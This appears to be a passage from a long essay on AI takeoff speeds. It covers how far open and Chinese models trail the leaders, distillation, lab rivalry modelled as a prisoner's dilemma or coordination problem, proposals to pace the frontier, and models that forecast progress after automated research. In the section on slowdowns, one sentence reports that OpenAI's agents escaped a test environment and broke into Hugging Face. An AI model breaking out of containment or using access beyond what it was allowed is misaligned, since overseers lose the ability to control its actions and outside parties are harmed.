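So far, the evidence mostly fits Christiano's view that takeoff will be gradual. Weak coding assistants came before capable agents, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled while AI was still mainly helping human researchers. Several companies have comparable agents. None of this rules out a later jump, and Christiano himself still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of their debate.

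### How far behind the followers are

Every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

There are more measurements for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which often come from Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several:

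| Ability tested | Published | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The later lags are longer, but they come from narrower tests, so they aren't good evidence that the overall gap is growing. The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability. The gap was smallest in January 2025, around the time DeepSeek released R1.

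Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how close a trailing lab can look to the leaders on benchmarks it chooses itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

A lag in months can also understate how far a follower has to go. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a lag of 3.4 months because it matched the score of GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. Both scored 51 on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The lag gives little indication of how long Z.ai would need to reach 60.

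Epoch AI's four-month lag has the same problem. It corresponds to eight points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A follower improving at OpenAI's pace would need about twice the reported lag to gain those eight points, and the leaders would have improved further by then. Epoch AI also found that top scores have risen faster since 2024, so the same lag in months now represents a larger difference in ability than it used to.

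The leading American labs are much closer to each other. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of each other, less than the uncertainty in their individual scores. The labs' unreleased models may have differed more.

### How distillation narrows the gap

AI companies now use "distillation" to mean training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a lab that is behind benefit from an expensive model without repeating all the work that went into it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about four billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

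Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get similar results with several times less compute. If the saving is fourfold, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute performs as if it had 40%. The evidence for the size of the saving is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the saving was several-fold on a graduate-level science test but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. A general-purpose model needs both skills, so the mathematics result is a poor guide to the overall saving.

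Distilling a model into a much smaller one also loses a lot of its ability. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Distillation helps a lab catch up but can't put it ahead. It works only on models the follower can use, so a leader can limit it by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers. The follower also has to do much of its own reinforcement learning, since a model learns some skills best from its own mistakes. Even if the follower understood a rival's new methods on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. Epoch AI concludes that a tenfold shortage of compute is probably too large to overcome, and chip controls make that shortage harder for Chinese labs to fix.

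### How a lead of months could grow

Automated research could widen the gap even between labs with equal chips. Suppose one lab follows the 17-month path that Chan and colleagues calculated for full automation, with each doubling of software quality quicker than the last, and a second lab follows exactly the same path some months later:

| Follower's lag | Leader's advantage in software at the start | Advantage after 17 months |
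|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4× | 8× |
| 4 months | 1.9× | 24× |
| 7 months | 2.9× | 71× |

The follower never falls further behind in time, but the leader makes more and more progress in the months that separate them. A four-month lead is eventually worth about as much as having 24 times the compute, which is more than the tenfold disadvantage that Epoch AI considers too big to overcome.

Leaks matter more in this situation than they do now. If copying halves the lag from four months to two, the leader's final advantage falls from 24-fold to 8-fold. If the leader spends three months using its best model for research before releasing it, and the follower can learn only from released models, the lag grows from four months to seven and the advantage rises to 71-fold.

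These figures depend on returns to research staying high. If each doubling took 31% longer than the last, a four-month lead would shrink from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold over the same 17 months. Diminishing returns, scarce compute and slow training runs therefore slow the field and also make it harder for one lab to pull away. The method also relies on both labs being able to run the same number of automated researchers. A follower with fewer chips would progress more slowly, so its lag would also grow in months.

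Epoch AI expects something like this within a few years, because the leading companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research. In April 2026 it judged the effect so far to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". We can't tell from the lags measured since then whether that has changed, because they come from different tests and cover only released models. A better check would record when each lab first used a model internally and when a rival first had one as good. METR collected the dates of first internal use for Anthropic's models, but nobody has published them for Anthropic's competitors.

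## Judging whether rivalry speeds the work and prevents a slowdown

Splitting chips and researchers among rival labs wastes some of both, but rivalry also pushes each lab to move faster than it would alone. Even Lambert, who expects friction to prevent an intelligence explosion, thought competition was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

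One way rivalry speeds the work is by raising spending. A lab that expects its rivals to buy more chips has to buy more itself or fall behind. This may be part of the reason chip sales jumped in 2023, but not all of it, because customers also wanted far more AI that year.

Rivalry also makes waiting riskier. A two-month safety check would use up half of a four-month lead, but only a sixth of a one-year lead. The leading American labs are so close together that any delay could put the leader behind a rival.

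The same pressure pushes labs to hand research over to AI. People who review code and approve training runs slow a lab down, so a lab that trusts automated checks sooner gains on its rivals. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warned that competition rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk".

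Release dates are a poor measure of whether rivalry speeds the work. In August 2026, Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, extrapolated the trend in releases and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that daily releases would make sense. A lab can also release more often just by dividing the same improvement into smaller steps.

### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

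Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for lab A. Lab B faces the same choice.

| What the labs do | A's payoff if the danger is moderate | A's payoff if the danger is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| A slows, B races | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B slows | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

If the danger is moderate, lab A does better by racing, whatever lab B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get a payoff of 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

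If the danger is severe, winning the race is worth less, since the winner may lose control of what it builds. Lab A then prefers to slow down if B does, but doesn't want to slow down alone. If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 1 + q, so A should slow down if q is above one half. Economists call this a coordination problem. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither lab wants to cheat once it trusts the other to slow down.

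Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the real labs in the first situation. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. These statements don't show which situation the labs are in, because in both columns the labs would rather slow down together than race together. It would be more informative to know whether a lab would keep an agreement it could break unnoticed.

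The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argues that frontier research has become so dangerous that a lab should stop even if others don't, and that its example would make it easier for them to stop too. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

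### How much trust a slowdown needs

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model how two firms might stop developing a dangerous technology. Both firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end the profits of both.

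If two firms each know that the other is rational and see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the growth in profits from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. But competition can still take them further than a monopolist would go. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while competing firms might continue until about 3.5.

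Fudenberg and Koh then make the situation more realistic. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival only after a delay, and the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. The danger is already so high that two rational firms would both prefer to stop at once. Trust is the probability that a firm gives to its rival being rational, and the outcome depends on how high it is:

| Trust | What happens | Range in one example |
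|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain | Below 9% |
| Intermediate | Rational firms might stop immediately or never | 9–17% |
| High | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever | Above 17% |

The ranges come from putting one set of the paper's illustrative numbers into its formulas. If a unit of time is a year, disaster strikes racing firms after one year on average, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. A firm that thought its rival was equally likely to be rational or crazy would be well inside the high-trust range. If two such firms were both in fact rational, the chance that they raced forever would be at most about 4%.

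These thresholds are low only because disaster comes so quickly, and firms would need more trust to avoid a later one. If disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, trust would have to exceed about 38% before firms had any chance of stopping.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms less willing to stop themselves, unless the news arrives quickly enough. In the original example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than about 28 months on average, both might stop at the start. If it takes between seven and 28 months, each would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, so neither ever stops. If it takes less than seven months, each does better by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who summarised the paper in *Import AI 468*, compares the combination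 of trust and checking that the paper calls for to nuclear arms control.

The least realistic assumption is that both firms know how great the danger is. Real labs disagree about this. A lab that believes the risk is small will keep going, and its rivals will find it hard to tell that lab from a crazy one. The model also assumes that the danger ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the danger continued at the same level afterwards, firms would gain no safety by stopping, so even a severe danger would not end the race.

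A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms choose their speed, pause and restart. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is low enough, and pacing is the only one if the danger is high enough. In between, either can happen. Faster safety research favours pacing, but hidden progress undermines it because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds.

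For real labs, the information that would help rivals trust each other can also help them compete. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence for this reason. OpenAI instead published its pretraining losses. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

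### What the labs have tried

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the signature list from that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and their companies endorsed the letter.

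The letter shows that many senior people are worried, but not that most employees are. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff and about 3% of OpenAI's had signed by that evening. The signatories also want different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's, while Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. This difference matters for forecasting because Ball's version would limit an acceleration without stopping it.

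*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has begun working with evaluators.

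Outside evaluators could address the problem of trust if other labs accepted them too. Agreements between companies are harder, because competition law may forbid rivals from coordinating their pace. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. Hammond suggests a narrow legal exemption that would let an industry group share safety practices, pay for independent testing and enforce coordinated delays.

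The companies' motives are also open to doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company currently winning. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A lab that favours limits in principle but opposes outside checks gives its rivals little reason to trust it.

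### A limit that labs could measure

In November, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman developed the idea a week later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal as a series of limits on superintelligence, with new safeguards required before each step up.

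A limit on pretraining loss has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, in that it still applies when researchers find a way to train a better model with the same chips. The improvement lowers the loss, which the limit is based on. A limit on compute would not cover such gains, even though they may be a large part of the current acceleration.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is strong, because reinforcement learning has greatly improved Anthropic's models while barely changing their loss. A lab could stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep making its models more capable with reinforcement learning.

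Despite the objection, labs could still use loss alongside other measures, as Pachocki had proposed, but they would have to negotiate and verify each additional measure. A lab that fears losing also has an incentive to favour the measure that restricts its rivals most. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on pretraining and reinforcement learning to different degrees, so no single measure would affect them equally.

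Labs have sometimes slowed down without an agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work. It later released GPT-6 Astra. So a frightening enough incident can overcome competitive pressure for a while, at least at the company responsible. The pause is much weaker evidence that several labs would slow down together before anything went wrong.

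### Whether China would pause

The US government's main objection to a pause is that China would not join it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

In the trust model, this means treating China as a rival that never stops. If that is right, an American pause would only give away the lead. But it is a prediction about how China would respond to an American offer to slow down, and Chinese officials could make the same prediction about the United States. Each government would then keep going because it expected the other to. Ball thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to start with, since many others would follow.

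Talks in 2026 have produced a way to report accidents but no limits on development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. The hotline might build some trust, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

The size of the American lead limits how much the United States could slow down alone. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If American labs halved their pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, the lead would disappear in about 14 months. It would probably last somewhat longer, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have less to copy.

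### Weighing the two dangers

Opponents of a slowdown fear that a less careful developer would take the lead. Amodei shares this fear, although he wants labs to slow down. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A lot of money is also at stake. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

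Others think automating research at full speed is the greater danger. Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei says extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to show many of the problems researchers need to study. He thinks even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

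The two sides would have to agree on how likely a less careful rival is to overtake the leading lab if it slows down, and on how much the extra time would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the leading lab races, 5% if it slows down and stays ahead, and 15% if the rival overtakes it. If p is the chance of being overtaken, the risk from slowing down is 5% + p × 10%, so slowing is safer if p is below one half. But if the extra time would reduce the risk only from 10% to 9%, slowing is safer only if p is below about one in six.

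All of these numbers are invented, but they show why agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't settle the argument. Two people could both accept the 10% and still disagree about how useful the extra time would be, how careless the rival is, or how likely the rival is to catch up. Bessent's argument is mainly about the rival, while Amodei's case for slowing down rests mainly on how useful the extra time would be. Better evidence about what safety researchers could do with another year would therefore help more than another estimate of the overall risk.

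### Entering competition in a forecast

A forecaster should estimate the loss from dividing the field separately from the gain from rivalry. Rivalry speeds up the field overall only if it increases the labs' total research effort enough to make up for the duplicated work. In the earlier example of four equal labs, total effort would have to rise fourfold if the labs share nothing, but only 1.6-fold if each can use half of its rivals' research.

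If each lab can use half of its rivals' work and rivalry doubles total effort, the four labs make discoveries 1.25^λ times as fast as a merged lab would without rivals. That is about 12% faster if λ is 0.5 and 25% faster if λ is 1. Nobody knows how much effort rivalry adds, because there has never been a frontier AI industry without it, so a forecaster should try a range of values.

A forecast needs a separate estimate of how rivalry changes the probability and length of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose a single project would have a 50% chance of spending a year at half speed, while rival labs would have a 10% chance. On average, the single project would lose 25% of that year's progress and the rivals 5%. Forecasting the slow year and the normal year separately is better than using the average, because neither case would match it.

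The observed pace of AI progress already includes the effects of duplicated work and rivalry, because competing labs produced it. Forecasters who start from that pace should adjust for competition only if they expect it to change, for example through a merger, a binding limit or one lab pulling far ahead.

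## Combining the brakes into a forecast of fast or slow takeoff

Expressing each brake's effect as a fraction and multiplying the fractions usually gives the wrong forecast, because the brakes affect one another. By this method, if scarce compute, diminishing returns and slow training runs would each halve the pace of progress, the three together would cut it to an eighth.

Some of the brakes overlap. Scarce compute is one reason that extra researchers achieve less, so an estimate of r (the returns to research effort) that accounts for fixed compute already includes part of the compute brake. Applying a separate compute penalty would count that part twice. Delays can also overlap, as when a lab carries out a safety review during a training run.

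Often one shortage limits how fast research moves. If a lab has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a week, it gains little when its agents go from designing 5,000 a week to 10,000. More chips would help a lot, until something else ran short.

A lab can also use progress in one area to make up for a shortage in another. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson imagined automated researchers making training 10,000 times as efficient. If the lab then cut its next training run from three months to one, it would lose a factor of three but still gain about 3,300-fold, two months sooner.

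Chan and colleagues review each friction separately. They call the evidence mixed but conclude that automation could plausibly overcome the frictions. Their estimate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half assumes that r stays high and that nothing else slows progress. A forecaster needs a model that includes more than one friction to judge whether automation could overcome them all at once.

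### Three ways to build a forecast

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model treats takeoff as a gradual handover of work from people to AI. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, the model starts from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates of the compute needed to train AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. It then uses a growth equation to forecast the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do nearly all of it. Davidson's median was about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

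The model includes chip research and rising investment as well as software, so growth in one can make up for slow progress in another. But it leaves out shortages of training data and any deliberate slowdown, and it assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over can switch to other work at once.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement to *AI 2027* that covers takeoff, divide the path to superintelligence into steps. For each step they estimate how many years people would need without AI's help on a fixed stock of hardware. They then divide by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up software progress:

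| Milestone | Multiplier | Median date | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | July 2027 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 | 95 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | April 2028 | – |

Four years of human work would take almost ten months at five times the normal pace and about two months at 25 times. Because the pace rises along the way, the simulation gives a median of about four months. The scenario in *AI 2027* is slightly faster and reaches superintelligence in December 2027.

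The forecast accounts for diminishing returns by increasing the number of years that progress would take with humans alone, and for other bottlenecks by lowering its estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but they expect research to become only five times as fast because teams still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law, even a fivefold speedup would require coding to take up about 80% of research time if teams worked as they do now. Their estimate is as high as five partly because they expect teams to reorganise, running smaller experiments and wasting less compute.

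The dates are less precise than they look. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and their interval for how long the last step would take if only humans worked on it runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, begins where AI has just taken over all AI research. Each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold, while compute stays fixed. Three quantities then largely determine what happens:

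- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves straight after automation. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. They use 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for scarce compute and for AIs getting smarter.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much more efficient it can become before no improvements are left. They use a factor of between a million and 10^16, and admit to a lot of guesswork.

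The model starts with a doubling time for software and multiplies it by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) after each doubling, where p measures how much extra parallel labour helps. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. The value of r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so any acceleration eventually ends.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. They put the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40%. Their forecast falls between an acceleration that soon dies out and the transitions of days or weeks that some writers have imagined. They gave AI 2027's median scenario, or something faster, roughly a 20% chance.

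| | Davidson's 2023 model | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | AI able to do 20% of cognitive work to AI able to do nearly all of it | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | After full automation of AI research |
| Compute | Grows | Training compute fixed | Fixed |
| Human caution | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Central result | About three years | About one year | Probably over three years of progress in one |

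The results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Moving from partial to full automation could take three years, and the year after that could bring several years' worth of progress.

One of the surveys behind Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up suggests that combining separate estimates can overstate the total effect. Asked directly, five researchers expected full automation to make overall AI progress about five times as fast, on average. When they estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average rose to 14 times. They may have forgotten some sources in their direct answers, or their separate answers may have counted the same gains more than once.

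### Where Lambert and Greenblatt disagree

All three models assume that AI can take over all of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt and Nathan Lambert argued about that assumption in the comments on Lambert's 2025 Interconnects essay, where Greenblatt responded section by section. Greenblatt thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely and considers AI 2027 aggressive but plausible.

*Benchmarks.* Greenblatt saw no conflict between an intelligence explosion and Lambert's points that labs train for the tests and that AI is improving broadly.

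Lambert wrote that research could speed up as much as AI 2027 claims only if inefficient code and slow implementation were all that held it back. Greenblatt replied that this is a reason to doubt a large gain from superhuman coders, which he expected to speed up research threefold rather than fivefold. But Lambert's objection doesn't count against AI 2027's later speedup multipliers, which assume an AI that beats people at the whole job of research.

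Lambert thought that training models on problems people already know how to set could as easily narrow the models' abilities as give them a scientist's perspective. Greenblatt suggested rewarding a model when its research ideas improve another model, at least at small scale, and training it to predict the results of experiments. He called the difficulty of teaching models to do research an open question.

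Lambert expected that training AI to act in many real-world settings would be as slow as progress in robotics has been. Greenblatt answered that superhuman AI researchers could solve this problem even if it would take people a long time. The software loop can run without robots, so this disagreement matters more for the economy than for the speed of AI research.

Lambert doubted that labs would give agents billions of dollars' worth of chips. Greenblatt thought they would if the agents were making extremely fast progress, and concluded that their underlying disagreement was about the returns to research.

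The main remaining crux is the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. Greenblatt thought this would take people roughly three to ten years, rather than 30, if they had no help from AI and a fixed stock of chips. He pointed out that the field took about ten years to get from AlexNet, an image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, to GPT-4. He acknowledged that growing compute drove much of that progress, which weakens the comparison. Lambert gave no figure, but Greenblatt took him to mean much more than five years.

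The length of this step matters more than the speed-up from coding. Suppose that AI's multiplier rises by a steady percentage with each bit of progress and reaches 25 at the end of the step:

| Time people alone would need | If coders make research 3× as fast | If coders make research 5× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 years | 17 months | 12 months |
| 30 years | 50 months | 36 months |

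With Greenblatt's figures, the step takes between a few months and a year and a half. If the step would take 30 years without AI, it takes three to four years with AI's help, which is enough to make takeoff slow. If AI only ever automates the narrow parts of research, the research speed multiplier never reaches 25. At a constant threefold speedup, 30 years of work would take ten years.

### When better chips and more money join the loop

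A software loop too weak to sustain itself might still be part of a stronger loop. Better AI can help design chips and earn money to buy more of them. In Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration, the strengths of separate loops add up.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an economy treated as a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth keeps accelerating if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

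Suppose that a 1% rise in research labour eventually makes software 0.8% better. If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets a lab run 0.8% more automated researchers. Each round adds less than the one before, so the acceleration dies out. Now suppose AI also does all the chip research, and the same rise in labour eventually makes hardware 0.3% better. The lab can then run about 1.1% more researchers, so each round adds more than the last, even though neither loop could sustain itself alone.

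In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. That figure is not a useful forecast, since real growth would reach physical limits first. But the simulation shows that a little automation outside software might be enough to keep growth accelerating.

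A brake on software alone may delay an acceleration without preventing it, because better hardware could still drive one. The delay could be long, since hardware takes years to design and build. A takeoff that relied on hardware would also be easier to see coming and would give governments more places to intervene, such as chip factories and power connections.

Davidson and colleagues also find that growth can still be explosive while there are tasks AI can't yet do, provided that automation advances quickly enough. Lambert doubts this, and whether he is right depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks.

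### A worked example with five brakes

Forethought's method can also show which brake matters most. The example below calculates AI progress over the 12 months after full automation, with the stock of chips fixed. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, which accounts for about half of AI progress, so a year of progress at today's pace equals about 5.3 doublings of software efficiency. The value of p is 0.3 throughout.

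Scarce compute for experiments determines the initial speed-up. The cautious, middle and aggressive settings for this speed-up are 2, 8 and 32. These are close to what a thousandfold rise in labour would produce when σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, 0.8 and 1 respectively. Diminishing returns determine r, and the distance to the limits of software determines how quickly r falls. The length of the year's last training run represents the slow steps, because discoveries made during the run come too late for the model it produces. A deliberate pause represents human decisions and rivalry. A six-month pause would require cooperation between labs, while labs in an all-out race might not pause at all.

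With every brake at its middle setting, the lab has ten months for research. The first doubling takes 17 days. The seventh takes only 15, but falling returns then slow the work, and the 18th would take 29. The lab completes about 17 doublings, which is equivalent to 3.2 years of progress at today's pace. Each row of the table changes one brake and leaves the other four at their middle settings:

| Brake | Settings (cautious / middle / aggressive) | Years of progress in one year |
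|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments (initial speed-up) | 2× / 8× / 32× | 0.9 / 3.2 / 4.9 |
| Diminishing returns (r) | 0.4 / 1.2 / 3.6 | 1.2 / 3.2 / 6.2 |
| Room for software to improve | 10^6 / 10^10 / 10^16 | 2.7 / 3.2 / 3.7 |
| Last training run | 3 months / 1 month / none | 2.8 / 3.2 / 3.4 |
| Deliberate pause | 6 months / 1 month / none | 1.8 / 3.2 / 3.4 |

Diminishing returns change the forecast most, by five years between the cautious and aggressive settings. Compute for experiments changes it by four years, and lowers it slightly more at the cautious setting. At that setting, software that improves twice as fast as today produces less than a normal year of AI progress, because half of normal progress comes from growing compute. If training compute kept growing at its present rate, it would add about half a year to every figure in the table.

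The example also shows how one limit can replace another as the main constraint. If r is 3.6, software reaches its limit after only five months. Raising the initial speed-up from 8 to 32 would make software reach that limit sooner, but the total for the year would stay at 6.2 years of progress. Raising the limit from 10^10 to 10^16 would increase the total to 9.9 years.

Multiplying the separate effects of the brakes exaggerates both extremes. With all five brakes at their cautious settings, the lab makes about three months of progress in the year, while multiplying gives six weeks. With all five at their aggressive settings, it makes 9.9 years of progress, while multiplying gives 12.

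These rankings depend on the width of each range. The values of r differ by a factor of nine, and a narrower range would make diminishing returns look less important. A pause could also last all year, in which case no other setting would matter. The calculation probably makes the training-run brake too mild, because it lets the lab's automated researchers benefit from every improvement immediately, while some improvements would have to wait for the next model.

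A forecaster who wants probabilities has to decide how likely each setting is and whether the settings are correlated. If experiments depend heavily on compute, for instance, both the initial speed-up and r should be low. Choosing the two values independently would produce too many middling results and too few extreme ones.

### How the forecasts of 2025 have held up

Nobody can yet check a forecast of what follows full automation, but people also made predictions in 2025 about the road towards it.

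Lambert's 2025 essay for Interconnects predicted that progress would "not be an obvious acceleration", and METR's estimate of 1.9 times suggests that this was wrong. Lambert deserves some credit for the word "obvious", since the change is harder to see in Anthropic's released models alone. Lambert also suggested that one could even argue research was slowing down, which looks even less accurate.

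Lambert also asked, as many did at the time, why models that had absorbed so much human knowledge made no discoveries. He thought the same weakness would limit them in AI research, but later results count against this. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a safety research problem, and that in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Lambert's narrower doubt, about whether AI will think of the next big change of approach, remains unresolved.

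So far, he has been right about how the work would be organised. He expected people and AI to do research together for a few years, and people at the leading labs still set the priorities and decide which projects get the most compute. But he wrongly assumed that this partnership would not noticeably change the pace.

AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the group behind the scenario, found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, had already put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it projected a smaller AI speedup of research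 before that point.

Progress has since become faster, and the evidence is less clear. One of the graders said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been at the time of the grading. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives most weight to uplift, the measured help AI gives people who write code, and less to revenue or the length of tasks that models can complete. That change seems sensible, because revenue can grow quickly without feeding back into research.

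If METR is right, Anthropic's overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Assuming that software used to supply half of progress and that compute's contribution has not changed, software is now improving about 2.8 times as fast as before, whereas without AI it would be improving about 1.4 times as fast. AI's multiplier on software progress was therefore roughly 2 in October 2026. *AI 2027* has this multiplier at 5 in March 2027 and 10 by the middle of that year.

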